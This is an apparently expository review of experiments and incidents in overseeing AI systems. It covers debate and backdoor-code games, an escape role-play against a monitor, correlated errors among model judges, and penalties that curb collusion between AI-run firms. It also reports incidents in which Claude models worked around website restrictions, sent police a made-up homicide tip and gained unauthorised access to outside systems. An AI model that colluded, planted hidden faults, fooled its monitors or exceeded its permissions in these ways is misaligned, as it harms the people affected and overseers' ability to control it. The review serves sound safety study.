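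In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers and the judge was the overseer. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed about level, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent. This held for three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better.

In Backdoor Code, the agent added a hidden fault to a program and the overseer had to notice it. Agents gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because more capable agents were better at producing a fault that worked at all. A working fault was no more likely to get past an overseer if a more capable model had written it.

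Wargames was a role-playing exercise about an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company. One model played the system, another played its monitor, and a third narrated events and decided after five rounds whether the system had escaped. Models with greater general ability did better as monitors but not as escapees. It is unclear how much this result reflects how AI systems would perform and how much it reflects the narrator's tendency to favor certain stories, especially since the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the games.

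### Nested oversight

An overseer can check a very strong agent indirectly through nested oversight, a form of layered delegation with small capability gaps between the levels. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next, until the chain reaches the agent.

More levels make each check easier, but every check must succeed. Engels and colleagues calculate the overseer's chance at each level from the ratings, multiply the chances together, and look for the number of steps that gives the highest result. The formula is simplest when both sides gain one rating point in the game for each point of general ability. Let the head start be the overseer's rating advantage over an agent of equal general ability. Then

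chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((gap / steps − head start) / 400))]^steps.

The table applies this formula to a total gap of 800 points.

| Steps | No head start | Head start of 400 | Head start of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 23% | 85% |

With a head start of 400, one direct check succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of four succeeds 33%. By the tenth step, the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit of making each check easier. With no head start, the agent is ahead at every level however small the steps are, so extra levels only add chances to fail. In this simplified model, layered delegation helps only with tasks that favour an overseer over an equally capable agent.

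From their measured ratings, Engels and colleagues calculated that the best achievable success rates at a total gap of 400 points were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half of the time. Success generally became less likely as the gap grew. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of oversight steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of ability, but one was best at high levels because the agents improved faster than their overseers.

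These rates are far below what people expect of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention the American standard for nuclear reactors, which allows core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. People might also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models, and the risk of failure would accumulate as it does along any chain of delegation.

However, Engels and colleagues did not run the chains. They tested single checks and calculated the rest as if the steps were independent. In practice, a mistake at one level could make mistakes at the next more likely, or a later level could correct it. The calculation also assumes that beating a model in a game makes it trustworthy enough to oversee others, but a villager who exposes the killer doesn't make the killer honest. A real process would need a way to correct the stronger model, which the games don't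 test.

The straight lines may not extend very far either, because they come from models of about GPT-4o's generation, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. The results are most useful for comparing kinds of task. They suggest looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more than the agent from each improvement in AI.

### How often models make the same mistakes

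Combining monitors helps only to the extent that they catch what the others miss. Using models from several companies may not be enough to ensure this, even though companies train their models separately.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on four-option questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, in which most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

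Some of this agreement may come from the questions. People who write multiple-choice tests include tempting wrong answers, which can lead different models to the same mistake. This could even explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy, if better models rule out the implausible options and are left with the tempting ones. But the cause makes little difference to an overseer, because two monitors that make the same mistake can't catch it for each other.

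Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for how often two models would agree because both are good:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so they would agree on 52% of questions. If they agree on 76% instead, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5, on a scale where independent models score 0 and models that always give the same answer score 1. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each option.

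When 130 models were each compared with models of similar accuracy from other developers, the more capable models were more alike. Harder questions made models only slightly more similar, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which may mean that companies' training methods are making their models more alike.

Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. A model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after correcting for accuracy.

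Kim and colleagues used one model's own answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated less capable models, because it missed mistakes it would have made too, and underrated more capable ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. An overseer who checks a stronger agent's work by redoing it will therefore reject much of what makes the agent useful. Sudoku avoids this problem because the overseer can check a solution without solving the puzzle.

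### Panels of judges

If models share so many mistakes, a panel of them contains fewer independent opinions than it has members. Statisticians estimate the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as follows:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on questions that 100 people had already answered. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, even a very large panel with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

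The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the main set of questions, and its best member on 71.8%. On the other three sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by accuracy barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing only the best model from each family also lowered the number of effective votes.

An earlier study found that panels of small models could outperform a single large judge. Kohli doesn't regard the results as contradictory, because that study compared panels with the average judge rather than the best one. An overseer without an answer key might not know which judge is best, so it could still have a good reason to use a panel.

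The panel also looks more useful if the overseer treats disagreement among the judges as a reason to investigate. On the main set of 1,000 questions, at least one of the nine judges was right on all but 51. The majority was wrong on about 280 questions, but the judges were unanimous on only 29 of those, so an overseer who investigated every disagreement would look at about 90% of the majority's mistakes. That would mean investigating 681 questions, which saves only about a third of the work of checking them all, and the overseer would have to be able to settle the disagreements.

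*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared weaker judges with some of the strongest models of 2026 at choosing the better of two answers. The three strongest judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time on a general set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of questions if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

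The strong and weak judges made few of the same errors. The table compares panels drawn from both groups on the general set, and its final column covers a set of safety questions.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Effective votes | Majority correct, general | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weaker judges | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three strongest judges | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
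| Six strong judges | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Six strong and five weaker judges | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three strongest judges did best on the general questions even though they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Independence adds little when it comes from judges who are often wrong, since some of their errors are probably little more than noise. On the safety questions, the strong judges were only slightly more accurate than the weaker ones, and the mixed panel did best. Weaker monitors therefore seem most useful to add on tasks where the stronger ones aren't much better. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority will be, so an overseer should test any panel on sample cases with trusted answers.

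### What games with known answers can measure

An answer key lets experimenters measure how often an overseer is wrong, which is very hard to do with real work. They can also test whether a critic helps and whether a monitor misses the same errors as the others. Failure in these experiments is a stronger reason to distrust an overseer than success is to trust one. If a judge accepts bad solutions to programming problems, which can be checked with tests, there is no reason to trust it to evaluate an economic strategy.

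Success may not carry over to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because they could verify the answers, and they leave open whether critics would help a judge assess a research plan. A critic in a programming debate can point to an input that makes the program fail, while a critic of a research plan may only be able to offer another opinion.

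Another limitation is that Engels and colleagues told models to deceive their overseers. They acknowledge that training the models to do so would have been more realistic. A model told to deceive for a few rounds may try less hard than one pursuing an aim it acquired in training. It may also be worse at deception than a model that has practiced, so the overseers' measured success rates could be too high.

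Weak models are also imperfect stand-ins for people. People work more slowly and tire, but they may be less alike than models are. Kohli estimated that panels of people answering the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panels of models. Kohli treated the people as interchangeable, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a few human monitors could add something that another model would not.

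In most of these experiments, the overseer only has to reach a verdict. Villagers in Mafia can also vote a suspect out of the game, and the monitor in Wargames tries to stop a fictional escape. None of the experiments measures whether the threat of a penalty would deter an agent from misbehaving.

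## Experiments with rules and penalties for groups of AI agents

Several studies from 2026 place AI agents under rules with consequences and compare how the same models behave when the rules change. The idea of keeping such rules outside the agents is older, and computer scientists call a software system that does this an electronic institution. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues illustrate it with a Spanish fish market, where sellers must deliver their fish and buyers must register before any trading, and bids must follow the auction's protocol, whatever the traders are thinking. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, distinguish two ways to uphold a rule. Regimentation makes agents unable to break it, while regulation leaves them able to break it but gets them to choose not to. A bank can regiment its own records so that no balance falls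 below zero, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has. Regimentation also prevents justified exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency, as *Governing Governance* (2017) points out. Punishing violations afterwards allows for exceptions, but a second penalty may be needed to enforce the first. If a passenger refuses to pay a fine for travelling without a ticket, a guard may have to throw him off the train.

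Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, apply this idea to current AI models. They propose a public file that lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the conduct that moves it from one to another. One program compares the agents' recorded actions with the file, and a second imposes the penalties. They argue that training and written instructions give a model rules but no penalty for breaking them, and that the model may override these rules when it has enough to gain. People also obey rules out of conscience or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents, so their design relies on penalties alone. Their proof that penalties can make compliance the better choice assumes that a penalty follows every violation.

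### A market with two firms

In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the framework on a simulated market. Two AI models each run a firm that can make the same two products. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units across the two, and a product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each model is told to maximise long-run profit. The models can see up to 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and can keep notes, but they can't send each other messages.

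In a 2024 experiment with a similar market, Lin and colleagues found that models often stopped competing and took one product each, which is more profitable under the experiment's costs and demand. One product cost the first firm $40 a unit and the second firm $50, and the other product cost the reverse. Each product's price started at $100 and fell by 50 cents for every unit the two firms made. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, sells both for about $63 and earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can make 60 units, charge customers $70 and earn $1,800.

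Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how far the firms specialised and how far a single firm dominated each product, compared with what competing firms would do. To measure dominance, they sum the squares of the firms' market shares. The competing firms in the example have shares of 64% and 36%, which gives 0.64² + 0.36² = 0.54. A fully divided market gives 1, which is 86% higher and counts as severe because it is above the 80% threshold.

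The firms operated under one of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the models' instructions included a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production, and a warning that someone might monitor their decisions. In the third, a program with no AI model enforced the rules. It compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds and checked for four warning signs: firms changing their output in step, outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.

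The program starts with a warning, which costs the firm nothing. If the signs persist, it can fine the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort it can suspend the firm for several rounds. Otherwise, it leaves production decisions to the firms. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its own and its rival's standing and advice on how to recover, including by making both products. A firm earns a credit towards a lower fine after two rounds of good conduct.

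Each regime had 90 runs. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the others.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The written prohibition made no reliable difference. With it, Grok-4 Fast's mean collusion tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

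The size of the fines fits this result. In the example, the lowest fine takes $630 of the $1,800 that a firm earns from a divided market, more than the $356 the firm gains by dividing it. By the deterrence condition, dividing the market is no longer profitable once the program fines a firm in about 56% of the rounds in which it does so. At the highest fine rate, fining the firm in 20% of those rounds is enough.

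The threat of a fine alone was rarely enough, though. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms seem to have learned from penalties they had already received. Learning this way works for small offences that an agent can repeat, but not for a coup.

### How much the enforcer had to see

The program had a complete and exact record of what each firm produced. Its designers had chosen the costs and the demand, so they could also calculate what the firms would do if they competed. A real competition authority would have to estimate both, partly from information the firms supply.

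Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not vary how well the program could detect market division, but the example gives some idea of how much detection matters. Suppose the program fines a firm in 80% of the rounds in which it divides the market and in 30% of the rounds in which it competes honestly. At the lowest rate, a dividing firm loses an average of $504 a round and a competing firm loses $152. The $352 difference is just short of the $356 gain from dividing the market, so division is profitable again. An enforcer with a checkability of 0.5 would therefore need fines heavier than the lowest rate. At the highest rate, the difference is about $1,007, which would still deter the firms.

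A more serious problem is that the program polices much the same things that the collusion tier measures. The firms also learn from its notices how to improve on those measures, which they could do without competing. If both firms made 30 units of each product, each product would sell for $70, the same as in the divided market. Each firm would earn $1,500, more than the $1,444 from competition. Since neither firm would specialise or dominate a product, the run would count as tier 0. The program might flag the firms' outputs as suspiciously alike, but the collusion tier would not reflect that similarity.

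The firms' combined profits fell from about $79,800 a run without governance to $66,800 with enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the drop to both less collusion and the fines, so it is only partial evidence that customers paid lower prices. They acknowledge that firms may learn to meet fixed thresholds without following the intent of the rules.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because firms under the enforced rules received regular feedback on their conduct, unlike firms under the written prohibition. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The designers had tested several versions of the rules beforehand and kept one that reduced severe collusion, although they used fresh runs for the final comparison. The program is simple, but people who understood the market well put a lot of work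 into it.

### A written rule that worked

The written prohibition may have failed more because of its particular wording than because written rules are ineffective in general. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, an agent had to find a specialist to work on a confidential file, and the more useful specialist belonged to another organisation. With no rule, the agent sent the file there improperly in 46 of 384 runs. A brief rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one to none.

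The detailed rule directed the agent to use a specialist inside its own organisation or ask for approval instead. The prohibition in the Cournot experiment was much harder to follow because competing firms also specialise to some extent, and the text did not specify how much was too much. It also directed each firm to maximise its own profit, which had led the firms to divide the market in the first place. The experiments also used different models, so the wording is only one possible explanation.

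A program that checked each action against the file's original permissions also kept violations to zero. Agents under the detailed rule never tried to break it, while agents under the program tried prohibited actions in 51 runs, and the program blocked them every time. In 44 of those runs, the agent still went on to complete the task properly.

The two methods would probably fail in different circumstances. A less cooperative agent might not follow the written rule. The program works without the agent's cooperation, but it needs a trustworthy record of what the agent is permitted to do. A similar program that relied on a less trustworthy record allowed 22 violations.

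### Better rules or a better model?

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compared two ways to improve a group of AI agents: giving them a more capable model, or changing the rules for how they share and check information. The more capable model was a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the smaller one was a version with 8 billion.

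In one task, the group had to find the right answer among 12 candidates using 16 cards, each stating one fact about the answer. No agent saw enough cards to solve the problem alone. Under Han's rules, four copies of the small model each transcribed four different cards. A program checked the transcripts against the cards and combined them into a table. The small model then answered from the table and was right every time. The large model, given the same number of attempts without the rules, was right 42% of the time.

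The advantage came from pooling the evidence, and a more capable model can't make up for missing facts. When only three copies took part and each saw two cards, accuracy fell to 26%, although the group still followed a similar procedure.

In another task, several reports repeated the same tempting mistake. The small model with rules beat the unaided large one by 68 points because a program checked each claim against a record instead of counting how many reports agreed. This is a good way to handle correlated errors when there is a record to check.

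The small models and the large model worked separately on the same problems, and all the agents were trying to find the right answer. The small models never had to check the large model's work or stop it from doing anything, so these results are not evidence that weak overseers can govern strong agents.

Han's experiments with audits address the question more directly. In a simulation, agents report their observations to a group, and some can profit from false reports. Without audits, the group was right 26.5% of the time. Auditing 10% of reports and penalising any falsehoods found raised this to 53.5%. The dishonest agents' success in steering the group towards their preferred option fell from 67.6% to 39.8%. Auditing also helped more than improving the agents' information. With better information (0.65 rather than 0.55 on Han's scale) but no audits, the group was 13.5 points less accurate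 than with the poorer information and audits.

By the deterrence condition, such a low rate of inspection works only if the penalty is at least nine times the gain, even when audits always recognise false reports. When audits could not distinguish false reports from true ones, none of the four penalty sizes Han tried improved accuracy. This is expected because the simulated penalties depended on detecting a violation. The result confirms that the simulation works as designed, but it is not an independent discovery about AI agents.

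The agents in this simulation were simple programs that adjusted to rewards, and Han has not shown that AI models respond in the same way. In a trial with Llama and Mistral models, none of the 2,400 decisions was a false report, whatever the chance of an audit or the size of the penalty. Han had decided in advance to expand the trial only if the models behaved strategically, and so stopped there. The models' honesty is encouraging, but with no false reports, the trial couldn't measure whether audits and penalties deter them.

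In another experiment, simulated reporters gave reports to a real model, which made the final decision. Auditing a quarter of the reports raised the model's accuracy from 46.7% to 80.0%. Presenting the same accepted reports in a more organised form made no detectable difference. So audits can help a real model by improving the evidence it receives, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would make a real model more honest.

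Some of the rules also stopped helping when the models were good enough. Han tested three more capable models on keeping a shared record up to date, sending questions to the right expert and dealing with self-interested reports. The rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal, and helped Gemini 2.5 Pro less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing on any task, apparently because it could work out from the raw material the information the rules would have given it. Each task had only ten matched trials, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

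Rules that help agents reason may therefore become unnecessary as models improve. But improvement doesn't remove the need for rules that restrain agents whose aims differ from the overseer's, because a model that can recognize unreliable reports may still have a reason to submit one.

### Penalties that punish the wrong agent

A penalty can also make agents behave worse. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), three copies of the same model play a game in which they hold 12 units of wealth between them and have three rounds to jointly contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short in a round, a rule decides which agent to eliminate. If they are still short after the last round, all the remaining agents are eliminated. Elimination stands in for consequences such as shutting an agent down. The agents' stated goal is to survive and become the richest.

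Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, five rules and 228 combinations of starting wealth and target. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for four of the models.

| Agent eliminated after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| One at random | 16% | 40% | 13% | 21% |
| Whoever gets the most votes | 18% | 76% | 13% | 47% |
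| The poorest | 48% | 71% | 16% | 46% |
| The richest | 9% | 37% | 29% | 58% |

The choice of rule changed the share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro and worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. Waiting until the end worked best for the other six models, but the comparison favours this more lenient rule because it gives the group three attempts before anyone loses anything.

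Eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the best rule for any model in any of the 228 situations. Suppose that the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. If the two richer agents contribute nothing in the first round, the rule eliminates the poorest agent, and they can still reach the target afterwards with their combined 11 units. Across the seven models, a poorest agent was out by the end of 30–87% of games under this rule.

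Stating who would bear the loss had a large effect. In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games when the instructions named the poorest as the target and in 22% when they did not, even though the rule was the same. Hiding the target protected the poorest agent less over three rounds. It was eliminated in 65% of those games, because the agents could often infer the rule from the first elimination.

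The penalties in this game do not depend on what an agent did. An agent that contributes generously may become the poorest and be eliminated for being poorest. Under random elimination, contributing protects an agent only if the group reaches the target. Institutional enforcement is supposed to tie consequences to conduct, and Chen's results show how badly things can go when a rule ties them to something else.

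Chen's experiment has no overseer. A program carries out the eliminations, and nobody inspects the agents' behaviour or decides whether it was acceptable. The results are evidence that the choice of penalty matters, and that a rule tested on one model may be unsafe with another. The experiment didn't test whether a weaker overseer could apply a good rule to a stronger agent.

### Refusing invalid acts

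Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, studied what happens when a system makes some violations impossible. They simulated a mining settlement where agents draw water, dig ore and haul it away. A program called the ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the simulated world, then either accepts it or refuses it and gives a reason. An agent therefore can't deliver ore that doesn't exist, even if it believes the ore is there.

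The researchers kept the ledger the same while changing the agents, which were originally fairly simple programs. In one experiment, they told these simple agents about a batch of ore that had never existed. Agents that trusted the source tried to act on the false report about 900 times per run, while agents that distrusted it never tried. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts, which kept the false claims out of the official record but couldn't stop the trusting agents from wasting their time.

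In another experiment, Marsden and colleagues replaced the original agents with copies of a DeepSeek language model. The ledger still worked, and no two agents received credit for the same piece of work. When another agent had reserved something they wanted, the DeepSeek agents gave up after one to three refusals, whereas the original agents tried about 41 times.

The DeepSeek agents made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, all true, so the experiment never tested whether the ledger would reject a false claim from them. The thousands of refusals in the other experiment involved the simpler agents. Marsden and colleagues also point out that no agent had an incentive to get around the ledger. The result is good evidence that a fixed program can contain mistakes by different kinds of agent, but weak evidence that it could contain a capable agent determined to defeat it.

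The settlement also had a tribunal, another program, which investigated collapses in the mine and could use physical marks and the inhabitants' beliefs as evidence. Saboteurs had caused some of the collapses at night, when nobody was watching. The tribunal blamed an innocent inhabitant in 4 of 102 sabotage cases when it had all the physical evidence, and in 60 when it had none. When the researchers withheld the inhabitants' beliefs as well, the tribunal blamed nobody and left all 102 cases unexplained.

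The beliefs became useful once there was a real witness. For each act of sabotage, Marsden and colleagues gave one eligible miner, if any was available, a true first-hand account. The tribunal correctly named the culprit from these accounts in 16 of 107 cases and never named the wrong person from them. An overseer who collects reports from many agents should therefore ask what each agent could have seen, because reports from agents who saw nothing can lead to false accusations, which may be worse than no report.

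### What the overseers were weaker at

In three of these experiments, simple programs restricted AI models with far greater general abilities. The Cournot program could fine models that were much better at planning than it was, a permission checker could block an agent that understood the task far better, and the ledger could reject a language model's actions.

However, each program was at least as good as the agents at its own job. Adding up market shares, looking up a permission and checking whether a batch of ore exists are easy for a program with the right records. Like Han Fei's ruler, each program only had to compare an agent's actions with a fixed standard. It did not have to judge whether a business strategy was wise or whether a complicated piece of work contained a hidden fault.

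The weak judges in the debate experiments had to make that kind of decision, but they could not punish anyone. Researchers could combine the two approaches by letting a weak judge fine a stronger model for faults the judge finds in the model's programs. They could then use an answer key to check whether the fines reduced all faults or only those the judge could recognise.

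## What oversight of deployed AI systems has shown

The clearest success so far in overseeing a more capable AI system also relied on a simple program that compared its work with a fixed standard. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), it came as about 17 million lines of code with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and built on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

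### A proof too long to read

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether the rules of logic allow each step of a proof. It can do this without any information about why the step is useful or where the argument is going. Each check is simple, so a computer can do a great many of them quickly. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one new checker can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

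Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to write it in a formal language, and AI has made that much faster. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, that took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. Here the agent's greater capability made the overseer's job easier, because a more capable agent can quickly write out its reasoning in full.

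The checkers can have faults too. In July 2026, Lean's official kernel and an outdated version of the main independent checker both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the official one missed. But in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura, who created Lean, explained that the false proof needed two unrelated faults, one in each program. A search with an OpenAI model then found more faults in the official kernel, and the independent checker caught all of them. The two programs' errors therefore seem much less correlated than those of most AI judges.

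Volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote one of the two, con-leche, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, so models from the same family produced both the proof and one of its checkers. That would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker, but the official kernel and the third-party checkers also accepted the proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless asked to.

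People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of this statement, but it can't detect that the statement differs from Fermat's. A badly worded statement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of it.

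For the Riemann hypothesis, this check was fairly easy. Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The check is harder for other theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, which takes about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He also found that about 38 of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

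A formal proof also doesn't show that a written argument published alongside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, did not match its written one. The formal theorem is still proved, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

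### Too many papers to judge

Proof checkers like Lean's can establish that a theorem is true, but a research conference also has to decide which theorems matter. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 members of the programme committee.

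In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee attributes the problem to AI tools that let people write papers on important questions without understanding them. It had expected 1,200–1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. The total exceeded that range even though each author may now appear on at most five papers. This is not very surprising, since the rule doesn't limit how many authors can submit.

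The other rules shift some of the burden of proof to authors. An AI-generated paper may take an afternoon to produce but several days to referee, and until now the referee had to find the fault. Authors must now put their names to a public paper, disclose any substantial use of AI, and explain the work in a 20–30 minute video. AI can help with the slides, but an author has to give the talk. If they don't upload the video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

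A weak overseer can enforce a rule like this because it is easier to tell whether somebody can explain a proof than whether a long proof is right. But the quality of a talk doesn't establish whether the proof is correct, since an author can clearly explain a proof with a hidden error or, out of nervousness, explain a correct one badly. Reviewers may also use AI models with the authors' consent, so some of the committee's work may become multi-model oversight. The committee calls the rules experiments, and it will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

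### What Anthropic noticed, and when

An agent on the internet may do something irreversible before anyone reviews it, whereas a conference can review a paper before accepting it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways its developers did not intend. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal and informed each agency involved and the White House.

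Detection can be slow. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense could not work here, because the police had no reason to think the message came from an AI model.

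Deciding was difficult partly because Anthropic's rules did not rule out submitting forms. They told the model only not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. A person would probably have understood that inventing evidence in a murder case was not allowed. In the confidential-file experiment, the detailed written rule that worked told the agent exactly what to do instead, but such a rule is difficult to write when the task can lead to any page on the internet.

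In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is regimentation, and it also stops useful tests, so it is hard to keep up for a product that customers buy because it can use the web.

An outside request helped uncover an earlier and more serious case. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. The models had been told they were in a simulation without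 internet access, but a configuration mistake had made this untrue, so the overseer was partly at fault.

The UK government's AI Security Institute noticed another set of problems itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual security safeguards, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. The institute published its own report and has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

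### Models that monitor models

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

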